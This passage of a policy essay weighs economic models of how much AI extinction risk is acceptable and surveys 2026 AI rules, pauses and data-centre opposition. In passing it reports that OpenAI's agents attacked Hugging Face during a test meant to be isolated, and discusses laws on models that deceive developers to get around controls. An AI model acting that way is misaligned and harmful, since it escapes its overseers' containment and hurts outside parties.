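Jones points out that poor people have more reason to accept risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Rich and poor people face the same risk of human extinction, unlike the risks they take when choosing a car, so one group has to live with the other's choice.

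Growth of 10% a year is also a generous assumption, since American output per person has grown by about 2% a year. If AI added only 2% a year, a yearly extinction risk above a third of a percent would be too high under Jones's rule.

### If AI also saves lives

Jones's second model assumes that the economy would grow 2% a year without AI, and that all the extinction risk comes when society adopts the technology. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% to raise annual growth to 10%. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the limit would rise to 29%.

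The acceptable risk jumps because extra years of life remain valuable even when extra consumption is nearly worthless. At the discount rate Jones uses, halving the death rate makes the future worth about a third more, which would justify a one-in-four risk even if nobody got any richer. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on better medicine than on greater wealth.

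Jones finds that giving more weight to the distant future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises his limit on acceptable risk to about 91%. This figure depends heavily on his assumption that the birth rate stays fixed. Fewer deaths then mean a population that grows faster forever, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much as the future without it. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

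Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to rebuild. He acknowledges that counting this difference could justify more caution.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the daily figure to argue that going without superintelligence is dangerous too. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will eventually die of the disease if untreated, but who could die tomorrow from the operation to treat it. Bostrom also takes catastrophic risks from technology seriously, and came up with the urn of inventions to illustrate them.

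His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

The arithmetic is right, but it implies that a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is slightly better than a certain 40 years, and hardly anyone would take that bet. If people discount future years at 3%, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44%. If AI added only 20 years to their lives, it would be 33% even without discounting.

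These limits differ so much that Hazell's 10% is clearly acceptable on some assumptions and clearly too high on others. The first six rows below come from Jones, and the last two from Bostrom's method.

| What AI would bring | Risk aversion | Highest acceptable one-time risk | Is 10% acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 1.01 | 35% | Yes |
| Growth of 10% a year | 2 | 4.9% | No |
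| Growth of 10% a year | 3 | 1.9% | No |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 2 | 29% | Yes |
| Infinite consumption at once | 2 | 7.1% | No |
| Infinite consumption at once, with the future barely discounted | 2 | 3.1% | No |
| 20 more years of life for people now alive | Not used | 33% | Yes |
| 1,360 more years of life for people now alive | Not used | 97% | Yes |

All of these figures compare using AI now with never using it. Slowing AI down means using it later, when it may be safer, and that requires a different calculation. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching AGI with the risk of waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the percentage increase in the chance of surviving the launch is greater than the percentage chance of dying from something else during that year.

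About 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that AI would end nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, but that it currently has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A year's delay would then benefit people now alive if it reduced that risk to about 9.3% or less. Even someone who counts only living people should wait a year for this modest reduction. The delay would do less harm if cures took decades to reach most patients, as they usually have.

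Bostrom's own results are similar. He finds that a low initial risk favours launching at once, unless safety research is moving extremely fast. At higher risks, the best delay is usually a few years. A long wait makes least sense when safety research is very fast, because a short delay is enough, or very slow, because even a long delay achieves little. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

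Others have found that the option of waiting changes the answer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added ordinary growth and safety research to Jones's model. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code and found cases in which the best policy begins with a pause.

### Do future people count?

Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If humanity survives and the number of births stays at about 130 million a year, another 130 billion people will be born in the next thousand years, about 16 times as many as are alive today. Counting them makes extinction far worse but doesn't change the number of deaths from a year's delay.

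Under Binder's rule, someone who cares only about whether humanity survives can ignore ordinary deaths and count only the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it only lowers the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%. Binder still found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk. That difference is a concern if a few people make the decision, especially if they are old and hope AI will save their lives.

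Some philosophers reply that nobody is harmed by never being born, so the loss of future people is no reason to let living people die. That view is easier to accept for one couple's decision not to have a child than for human extinction. But someone who rejects it still has to decide how many living people to put at risk for people who may never exist.

In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that finding the best timeline would require considering other important factors, and that he left the analysis of existential risk for future work. Häggström still considers the paper mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter expected people to quote its calculations in support of going faster, despite the disclaimers. Another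 defended studying the interests of living people separately, as one part of a fuller moral view.

### Harm that people can't undo

Hazell's other reason for caution, the difficulty of changing course, can justify slower adoption even if AI has no chance of causing extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that makes many industries more productive but could also be misused. Nobody knows at first how serious the misuse will be, but society learns more over time. They find that the best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

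They also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. This is counterintuitive because people normally want to adopt the most promising inventions first.

A simplified example shows how faster improvement can strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose an industry adopts AI, discovers that it does damage, and can't go back. The damage starts at $1 billion a year and grows as fast as the technology improves, and we discount future losses at 5% a year. If the technology improves by 2% a year, the total loss is 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or about $33 billion. If it improves by 4% a year, the loss is $100 billion. The faster improvement triples the loss but barely changes what the industry gains by adopting AI this year instead of next year, so waiting becomes more attractive. If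 the industry could abandon AI as soon as the damage appeared, it would have much less reason to wait.

Companies tend to adopt such a technology too quickly because other people bear some of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that one rule for the whole economy helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best results might come from combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. An economist could accept this case for special governance without believing any of the more frightening scenarios.

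The economist Joshua Gans agrees that harm from AI may be hard to reverse. But in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can discover harms while they can still limit them. This is a good answer if people learn from using AI and not just from waiting. A hospital that tries a diagnostic system in one ward will learn more than a hospital that waits a year. But an experiment helps only if the harm stays inside it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

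Slowing a technology can also discourage useful work that nobody meant to stop. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants, which found that patents fell by 35% after manufacturers faced a possible extension of their legal liability. An AI rule that developers found hard to interpret could similarly discourage work on harmless products.

### Science and engineered pandemics

Most of these models use invented figures for risk. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) uses forecasts, but for biology rather than AI. Clancy was a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he wanted to know whether speeding up science still does more good than harm if it may help terrorists engineer viruses. He leaves out AI risks partly because companies drive AI progress, while most basic biology happens in universities.

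Clancy imagines pausing science for a year. The pause would delay a "time of perils," in which small groups can make terrible biological weapons, but it would also leave everyone who lives later slightly poorer and less healthy. He estimates that a year of science raises a person's lifetime well-being by about 0.13% through higher income and 0.26% through better health. In his preferred model, science does more good than harm unless the new weapons would kill more than about 0.13% of people a year, or roughly 10 million at the present population.

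Clancy's forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which about 170 people debated dangers to humanity. Half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events, and half were experts on particular risks. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. Clancy converted both groups' answers into yearly risks during the time of perils. The table shows his estimates, with the return on science measured against giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

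| Estimate | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths each year, as a share of the population | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on a dollar spent on science, ignoring extinction | 68 times | 48 times |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| How much the long-run future must be worth before a pause is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's world well-being | 95 to 472 years of today's world well-being |

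If extinction is impossible, science is clearly worth it on either group's forecasts. If extinction is possible, most people who believe the experts would probably want the pause, because they hope civilisation has more than a few good centuries left. Someone who believes the superforecasters would in that case want the pause only if they valued the distant future very highly.

Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, and so perhaps best understood their arguments, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The third of participants who worried most about AI also gave much higher chances of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, 0.14% by 2100 compared with 0.01% among the least worried third. Since AI has nothing to do with asteroids, some of them may have been pessimistic in general. An earlier project asked experts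 to forecast biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. Their median estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one happened.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. A forecaster who isn't worried can understand why others are and still be wrong. We can also learn little from attacks that kill a few people about a weapon that could kill everyone, as Clancy partly recognises.

Clancy gives the experts a one-in-four chance of being right, an even chance that the dangerous discoveries haven't already been made, and an even chance that faster science wouldn't produce defences in time. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. Like Hazell's 10%, this doesn't settle whether the risk is worth taking, because 6% of the experts' extinction risk is still about nine times the superforecasters' figure. That would lower the break-even value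 of the future to roughly 2,000 years. The calculation leaves out cases in which faster science reduces the risk, and these could cancel the effect. Clancy prefers not to combine the numbers, because he distrusts models so far from anything people have experienced.

He advises speeding up science and reducing its dangers separately, as a government might cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy. This is close to the exception claim, since it combines general support for progress with specific measures against its most dangerous parts.

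Readers of Clancy's summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, argued mostly about discounting. One objected that even a 1% discount rate gives almost no weight to people living 10,000 years from now, so our distant ancestors could have justified preventing our civilisation for the sake of a slightly better meal. Others replied that those ancestors could not have predicted how their choices would affect us. Clancy discounts the future because of this uncertainty, not because he thinks later people matter less. That makes sense for most policies, but we can be fairly sure that extinction would still matter in 10,000 years.

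### Does progress bring its own end closer?

Economists usually assume that if all progress happened a year sooner, everyone afterwards would be better off. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose civilisation has four years left, and the quality of life in those years will be 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. Now suppose we advance all progress by a year. If an asteroid will destroy the Earth on a fixed date, people get 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. But if humanity will destroy itself with something it invents after reaching level 4, the invention also arrives a year sooner. People then get only 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9, because they lose the first year without gaining a better one at the end.

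Christiano argued that faster progress makes little difference to distant generations. Ord goes further, arguing that faster progress could leave humanity with less good life in total. His argument doesn't depend on whether past progress was good. In the example, each year is better than the one before, so a historian who studied the first three years would find only improvement.

Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad. He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he describes himself as an optimist who would like someone to close the gap in the argument. His reasoning also doesn't show that stagnation would be better. Some defenders of progress think a stagnant society will start to decline before long and become more vulnerable to disasters of every kind. Even irrationalitycommunity, in *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, calls Ord's argument powerful.

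The best reply is that faster progress might shorten a dangerous period for humanity. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. A yearly extinction risk of 1% for 50 years adds up to about 40%, but a risk of 1.5% for 25 years adds up to about 31%. Faster growth would then lower the total risk even though it made each year more dangerous. This works only if people spend more on safety as they get richer, and do so in time. They have spent more on health and environmental protection as they grew richer, but they may not do the same with AI.

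Neither argument is directly about slowing one technology while the rest continue. If AI is the invention most likely to end humanity, delaying it could postpone extinction without giving up progress in housing or vaccines. This is an example of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this for long, because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." But he allowed that secrecy might keep them apart for about five years. Clancy points out that even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

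### Which assumptions matter most

The models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions. The result of Jones's first model depends heavily on whether more wealth keeps improving lives, but this matters much less once AI can also prevent deaths. The choice of whether to count future people can change the answer by more than any plausible error in the economics, and no experiment can settle it. The answer also depends on the size of the risk, and the extinction estimates of Clancy's two groups of forecasters differed by a factor of more than 140, even though the groups had read each other's arguments.

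Whether to slow AI down, though, depends most on how much safer a delay would make it. A one-year delay that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would be justified even if we counted only people alive today and assumed that AI would have saved all 62 million who died that year. A delay in which nobody learned anything would not be justified, and one that let a more careless developer take the lead could increase the risk.

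None of this requires a stricter standard for AI than for other technologies. The same calculation would give no reason to delay bicycles, because they can do only limited harm and people can stop riding them. Barnett could therefore keep his favourable rule of thumb and still support slowing AI, as long as the delay improved safety enough.

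## What special rules for AI exist or are proposed, and do they stay narrow?

People who want special treatment for AI disagree about what it should be. Elmore wants to halt the most advanced work, while several governments have chosen to regulate only the largest developers. Buterin hopes to speed up protective technologies, and Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, would invest in solutions without slowing AI down. Others would rely on general law. Someone who believes in a single dial of progress would expect special rules to spread, and by December 2026 enough were in place to check whether they do.

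### A pause

Elmore now runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more capable AI. In WXXI's radio segment *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (March 2026), she said she supports regulation but thinks a rule against one kind of harm can't keep up with systems that are improving at almost everything. She wants work on the most capable systems to stop until people can predict and control them.

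She proposes to do this by controlling hardware. Developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and at almost every stage of production only one company can do the work. Elmore said that TSMC alone makes 90% of the chips and that Nvidia controls most of the supply. Governments could limit production and track existing chips.

The main objection is that somebody else would carry on. The programme played a clip in which Amodei said nobody can stop AI, because even if every American company quit, China would win. Elmore called this an excuse. She said Chinese companies can never overtake American ones because they train their models on the output of American models. She overstates this, since DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also train large models from scratch, but losing the American models would probably slow them down.

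The kind of pause mattered a lot in the 2023 debate about pausing AI. No participant defended the six-month halt that Musk and others had requested. One reason was that chips would keep improving during the halt. Companies could then make one sudden jump when it ended, instead of small steps that researchers could study. Some participants preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have better systems to work with, but people might not recognise that moment.

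Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, in some cases by working remotely. Barnett worried that a pause might never end, like some supposedly temporary moratoria on other technologies. David Manheim was more hopeful about international agreements. He thought most treaties do some good even if they don't fully work, and cited the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals.

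A pause could also start narrow and become broad for technical reasons. Chips get faster and training methods get more efficient, so a developer needs less hardware each year to build the same system. A ban that covers only giant computing centres today would eventually have to cover much smaller ones, even if everyone who wrote it wanted it to stay narrow.

### Rules above a threshold

A threshold rule covers only developers above a certain size, usually measured by the computing power used to train a model. Samuel Hammond, an economist who works on technology policy, defended this approach in "Ninety-five theses on AI" (2024). He considers most proposed AI rules premature or badly designed, and wants deregulation across most of the economy. But he wants the government to monitor the few laboratories trying to build AGI. He thinks computing power is a simple and fairly reliable way to identify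 them, at least for now.

The usual American threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, which few organisations can spend on one model. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would fall to about $35 million in four years, and the rule would cover more developers unless legislators changed it.

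The main objection is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. A threshold based on capability would track danger more closely, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether it crosses the threshold. Legislators have therefore combined the two approaches. They use computing power and revenue to determine which companies have duties, then require those companies to define the capabilities that would make a model dangerous.

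### Defences and solutions

Buterin calls his approach "d/acc," where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, better indoor air and software that is much harder to break into. He also wants defences that don't depend on a powerful central authority, because that authority could itself become a danger. This approach relies more on funding and inventors than on prohibitions.

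Clean air protects people from an engineered virus no matter who made it, but it wouldn't restrain an AI system that was more capable than its makers. Buterin, who invented d/acc, seems to recognise this. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he would consider having a way to impose a kind of pause, by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical time.

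In his exchange with Clara Collier, Crawford denies that there is a single dial of progress, and says society can and should steer which technologies it creates. But he asks how anyone can know in advance which ones will do more good than harm. As an example of this difficulty, he and Collier discuss Bostrom, who thought when he introduced the idea of differential development that people might have to build AGI faster so that it could protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford says he hears much more advocacy of differential development in the abstract than analysis of particular fields. He thinks that without that analysis, the idea turns into general calls to slow down.

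He would rather put the effort into solutions. He wants companies to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards, and he wants society to prepare for pandemics and cyberattacks whether or not AI causes them. His historical model is Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers spent years around 1900 developing tests for electrical parts and building materials. He credits this work with greatly reducing the number of fires. He opposes licences for chips or training runs, and any new agency that would have to approve AI systems before release.

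The weakness of this proposal is that companies may not run the tests. Fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories because they had to pay for fires, but insurers don't have the same incentive to prevent human extinction, since they would never pay a claim for it. A company that skips a test may also gain time on its rivals. Crawford's solutions may therefore need some legal requirements, though not necessarily the licensing he fears.

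### Leaving AI to general law

The Trump administration took a similar position in March 2026, when it sent Congress a framework for legislation. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the framework opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and favoured existing regulators and industry standards. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," but to let states keep their general laws on matters such as consumer protection and zoning.

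Existing regulators know their own fields, so an agency that approves medical devices can probably judge a diagnostic program better than a new AI office could. But these agencies mostly oversee products that people are already using or want to sell. A model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory, like the main one in the attack on Hugging Face, has no obvious regulator. Liability law has a similar gap, because it compensates victims after the harm and so can't help if nobody survives.

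Congress hasn't adopted the framework. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override those laws since then: an executive order, the framework and a proposed statement by a federal agency, none of which is a statute.

### Whom the new rules cover

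California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as following the same template. All three apply to "frontier developers," which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before.

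Every frontier developer must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Only the large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as firms that a federal draft with the same revenue test would cover. A new company with billions from investors but few customers could train an equally powerful model and avoid the heavier duties.

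New York's RAISE Act originally identified developers by how much they spent on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a revenue test to match California's, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A business that merely buys an ordinary AI program doesn't count as a developer under the act.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test and covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission's guidelines use 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

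The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the narrowest, because it covers only the six companies whose executives signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

| Rule | Start | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
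| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU, whatever their revenue; stricter above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the line, also risk assessment, security and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" uses | December 2027 and August 2028, after a delay | Organisations that supply or use AI for listed purposes such as hiring and credit, or in regulated products | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |
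| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Public safety plan; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; some university research is exempt | Similar, with registration and reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | The same thresholds as California | Similar, with a yearly independent audit |
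| White House accord | September 2026, voluntary | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |

Duties have grown from one American state's law to the next, but the laws still cover the same group of companies. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, while New York generally gives three. Illinois then added audits. New York Governor Kathy Hochul is considering further requirements, including "kill switches" to isolate or shut down an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois also barred its towns and counties from making their own AI rules, so in that respect its law left less room for other special rules for AI.

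These laws may even be too narrow. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that an attack like the one in July met neither condition.

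### Who supports the narrow laws?

California, New York and Illinois have supported other kinds of building while restricting AI, which is not what we would expect if restricting AI turned down a general dial. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, is one of the state's best-known campaigners for more housing. The year SB 53 became law, Newsom also signed Wiener's bill to allow taller apartment buildings near public transport, and another bill that exempted most new housing within cities from environmental review. Hochul told New York's state power authority to develop a new nuclear plant six months before she signed the RAISE Act. Illinois lifted its ban on large new reactors in 2026, the year it adopted SB 315.

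The policy of three large states is now roughly to build more and have special rules for frontier AI, a combination that believers in the dial consider too subtle for politics. Three states are too few to prove that narrow rules never spread, and housing and electricity were so expensive that politicians had their own reasons to build.

Such rules also have support on the right. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature who used to work in sales at Google, proposed a bill with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A House committee passed it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" and that the bill was "unfixable." The bill died in the senate. Seven months later, the administration signed an accord calling for companies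 to take several similar precautions. Fiefia's bill was broader than the others in that it also required large developers to write child-protection plans for popular chatbots.

The same threshold appears in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and openness about risk. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. They also report that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which may improve the chances of Trahan's version. It isn't law yet.

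### Are rules about uses broader?

Hammond argues that regulating AI by use or risk sounds friendlier to markets than regulating the technology itself, but often covers far more. His example is the EU's AI Act, which lists hiring, credit scoring and marking exams among its high-risk uses. The Act gives duties to organisations that use such systems as well as to those that make them, so a bank or a school can have obligations without having trained a model.

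American states have also passed special rules for AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered companies that make or use AI for important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a job or a loan. Texas requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The Texas rule therefore applies to small clinics, which have little in common with a laboratory that spends $140 million on a training run.

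Hammond is right about these laws if we count the organisations they cover. But a rule about one use can be very narrow. A New York law, for example, applies only to operators of AI companions, who must remind users that they are talking to a program and try to detect signs of suicidal thoughts. The European law is broad because legislators listed many uses at once. The American frontier laws are narrow mainly because their thresholds are high, since the EU also regulates models directly but reaches many more developers.

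The number of organisations is also a poor guide to the burden on each. Telling patients about a chatbot costs a clinic much less than an annual audit costs a laboratory. And the two kinds of rule deal with different problems. An audit of OpenAI won't help someone whose job application was wrongly rejected by a crude screening program. Hammond's comparison helps someone worried about catastrophe choose where to start, but it doesn't show that rules about uses are unnecessary.

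In 2026 governments delayed or weakened broad AI rules but kept or added narrower ones. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, due to start in August, but left its duties for general-purpose models in force. In May, Colorado replaced its law with a lighter one that relies mostly on notices, after xAI and the US Justice Department had sued. Two months later Illinois adopted SB 315. This may be because a duty on every employer gives many more businesses a reason to complain than a duty on five or six rich companies does.

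Fear of extinction doesn't explain the rules about how AI is used. The European Commission proposed its high-risk list in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose models later. New York City also passed a law on hiring algorithms in 2021. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes, privacy and consumer protection as the subjects of the recent state bills. The extinction warnings of 2023 may have made legislators more interested in AI, but these concerns are older and have their own campaigners.

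### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

In July 2026 an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" argued for slower development. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," published on 12 September, set out three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on how fast to advance, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

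Amodei is optimistic about technology. In 2024 he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. But he has a commercial interest in an agreed slowdown, which could protect the companies already in the lead. The second step may also be hard to carry out, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law.

Elmore was sceptical of him well before the essay. In March she accused Anthropic of asking for regulation in public while its lobbyists worked against state rules in private. She also argued that shutting the company down would achieve more than asking politicians to regulate it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, which is some evidence against the first accusation, though a company can support one bill and lobby against others.

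A little over two weeks after Amodei's essay, the White House accord took up part of his first step by committing six companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it doesn't slow anyone down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model, so each company can choose its own. The accord is about as narrow as a rule can be, since it is a voluntary promise that the six companies could ignore without breaking the law.

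### The reaction against data centres

The best evidence that special rules for AI don't stay narrow is the opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local data centre measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Many of the measures applied only to facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts of power. In April, Maine's legislature had passed a temporary halt on permits for large data centres, but the governor vetoed it, and in August Texas had paused grid approvals.

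Local opponents also blocked or delayed data centre projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion by June 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project cited in WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Part of the increase may reflect companies trying to build more data centres.

These limits apply to a data centre whether it trains AI models, stores a bank's records or streams films. Conserve Ohio wants to put a state-wide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts to the voters. Austin Baurichter, one of its organisers, accepts that the ban would affect more than AI. He told WVXU that he would gladly give up part of his internet connection so that he could drink the water (*2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026). The group had roughly 150,000 signatures and will probably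 need more than 459,000.

The opponents talk about problems such as electricity use, water use and noise, not extinction. The backlash would support the dial view if the warnings about extinction had caused it. In CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box*, Jessica Baker, another organiser in Ohio, named electricity and water, and said many parents were afraid that on-site power generation would give their children asthma. In CBS News' *Data centers could be focus of Massachusetts ballot question in 2028*, 76% of voters in exit polls said they would oppose a data centre in their community, and many expected harm to the environment and resources. A Massachusetts state senator passed on complaints about turbines that sound like jet engines. The pause in Texas concerned access to the electricity grid.

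The timing also suggests that fear of extinction didn't cause the movement. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) describes journalists in The Dalles, Oregon, trying to find out how much water Google's data centres used in 2021, two years before the statement on extinction. The movement didn't need worries about AI to start or grow, though local campaigners may have some that reporters and pollsters didn't ask about.

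The connection is stronger in national politics. Senator Bernie Sanders, who backs a national moratorium on new data centres, has also warned that people could lose control of superintelligent AI. Elmore would prefer a global pause agreed on for safety reasons, but she called the proposal he made with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a form of hardware control and a possible stopgap. So people who fear extinction have joined a campaign that others began for different reasons. Their support may help it spread, which is a weaker version of what believers in the dial predict.

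Local limits would be a poor substitute for a pause. If each chip in the earlier calculation needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 25-megawatt data centre could run nearly 18,000 of them and reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over five months. Developers can also build elsewhere. An industry analyst told CNA that data-centre capacity under construction in the United States rose by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026.

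Limits on data centres could also obstruct other kinds of building. Most of the measures mention data centres specifically, but one in Grove City, Ohio, would require voters' approval for large developments, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*. Depending on how officials define "large," a rule that people wanted because of data centres could stop a block of flats.
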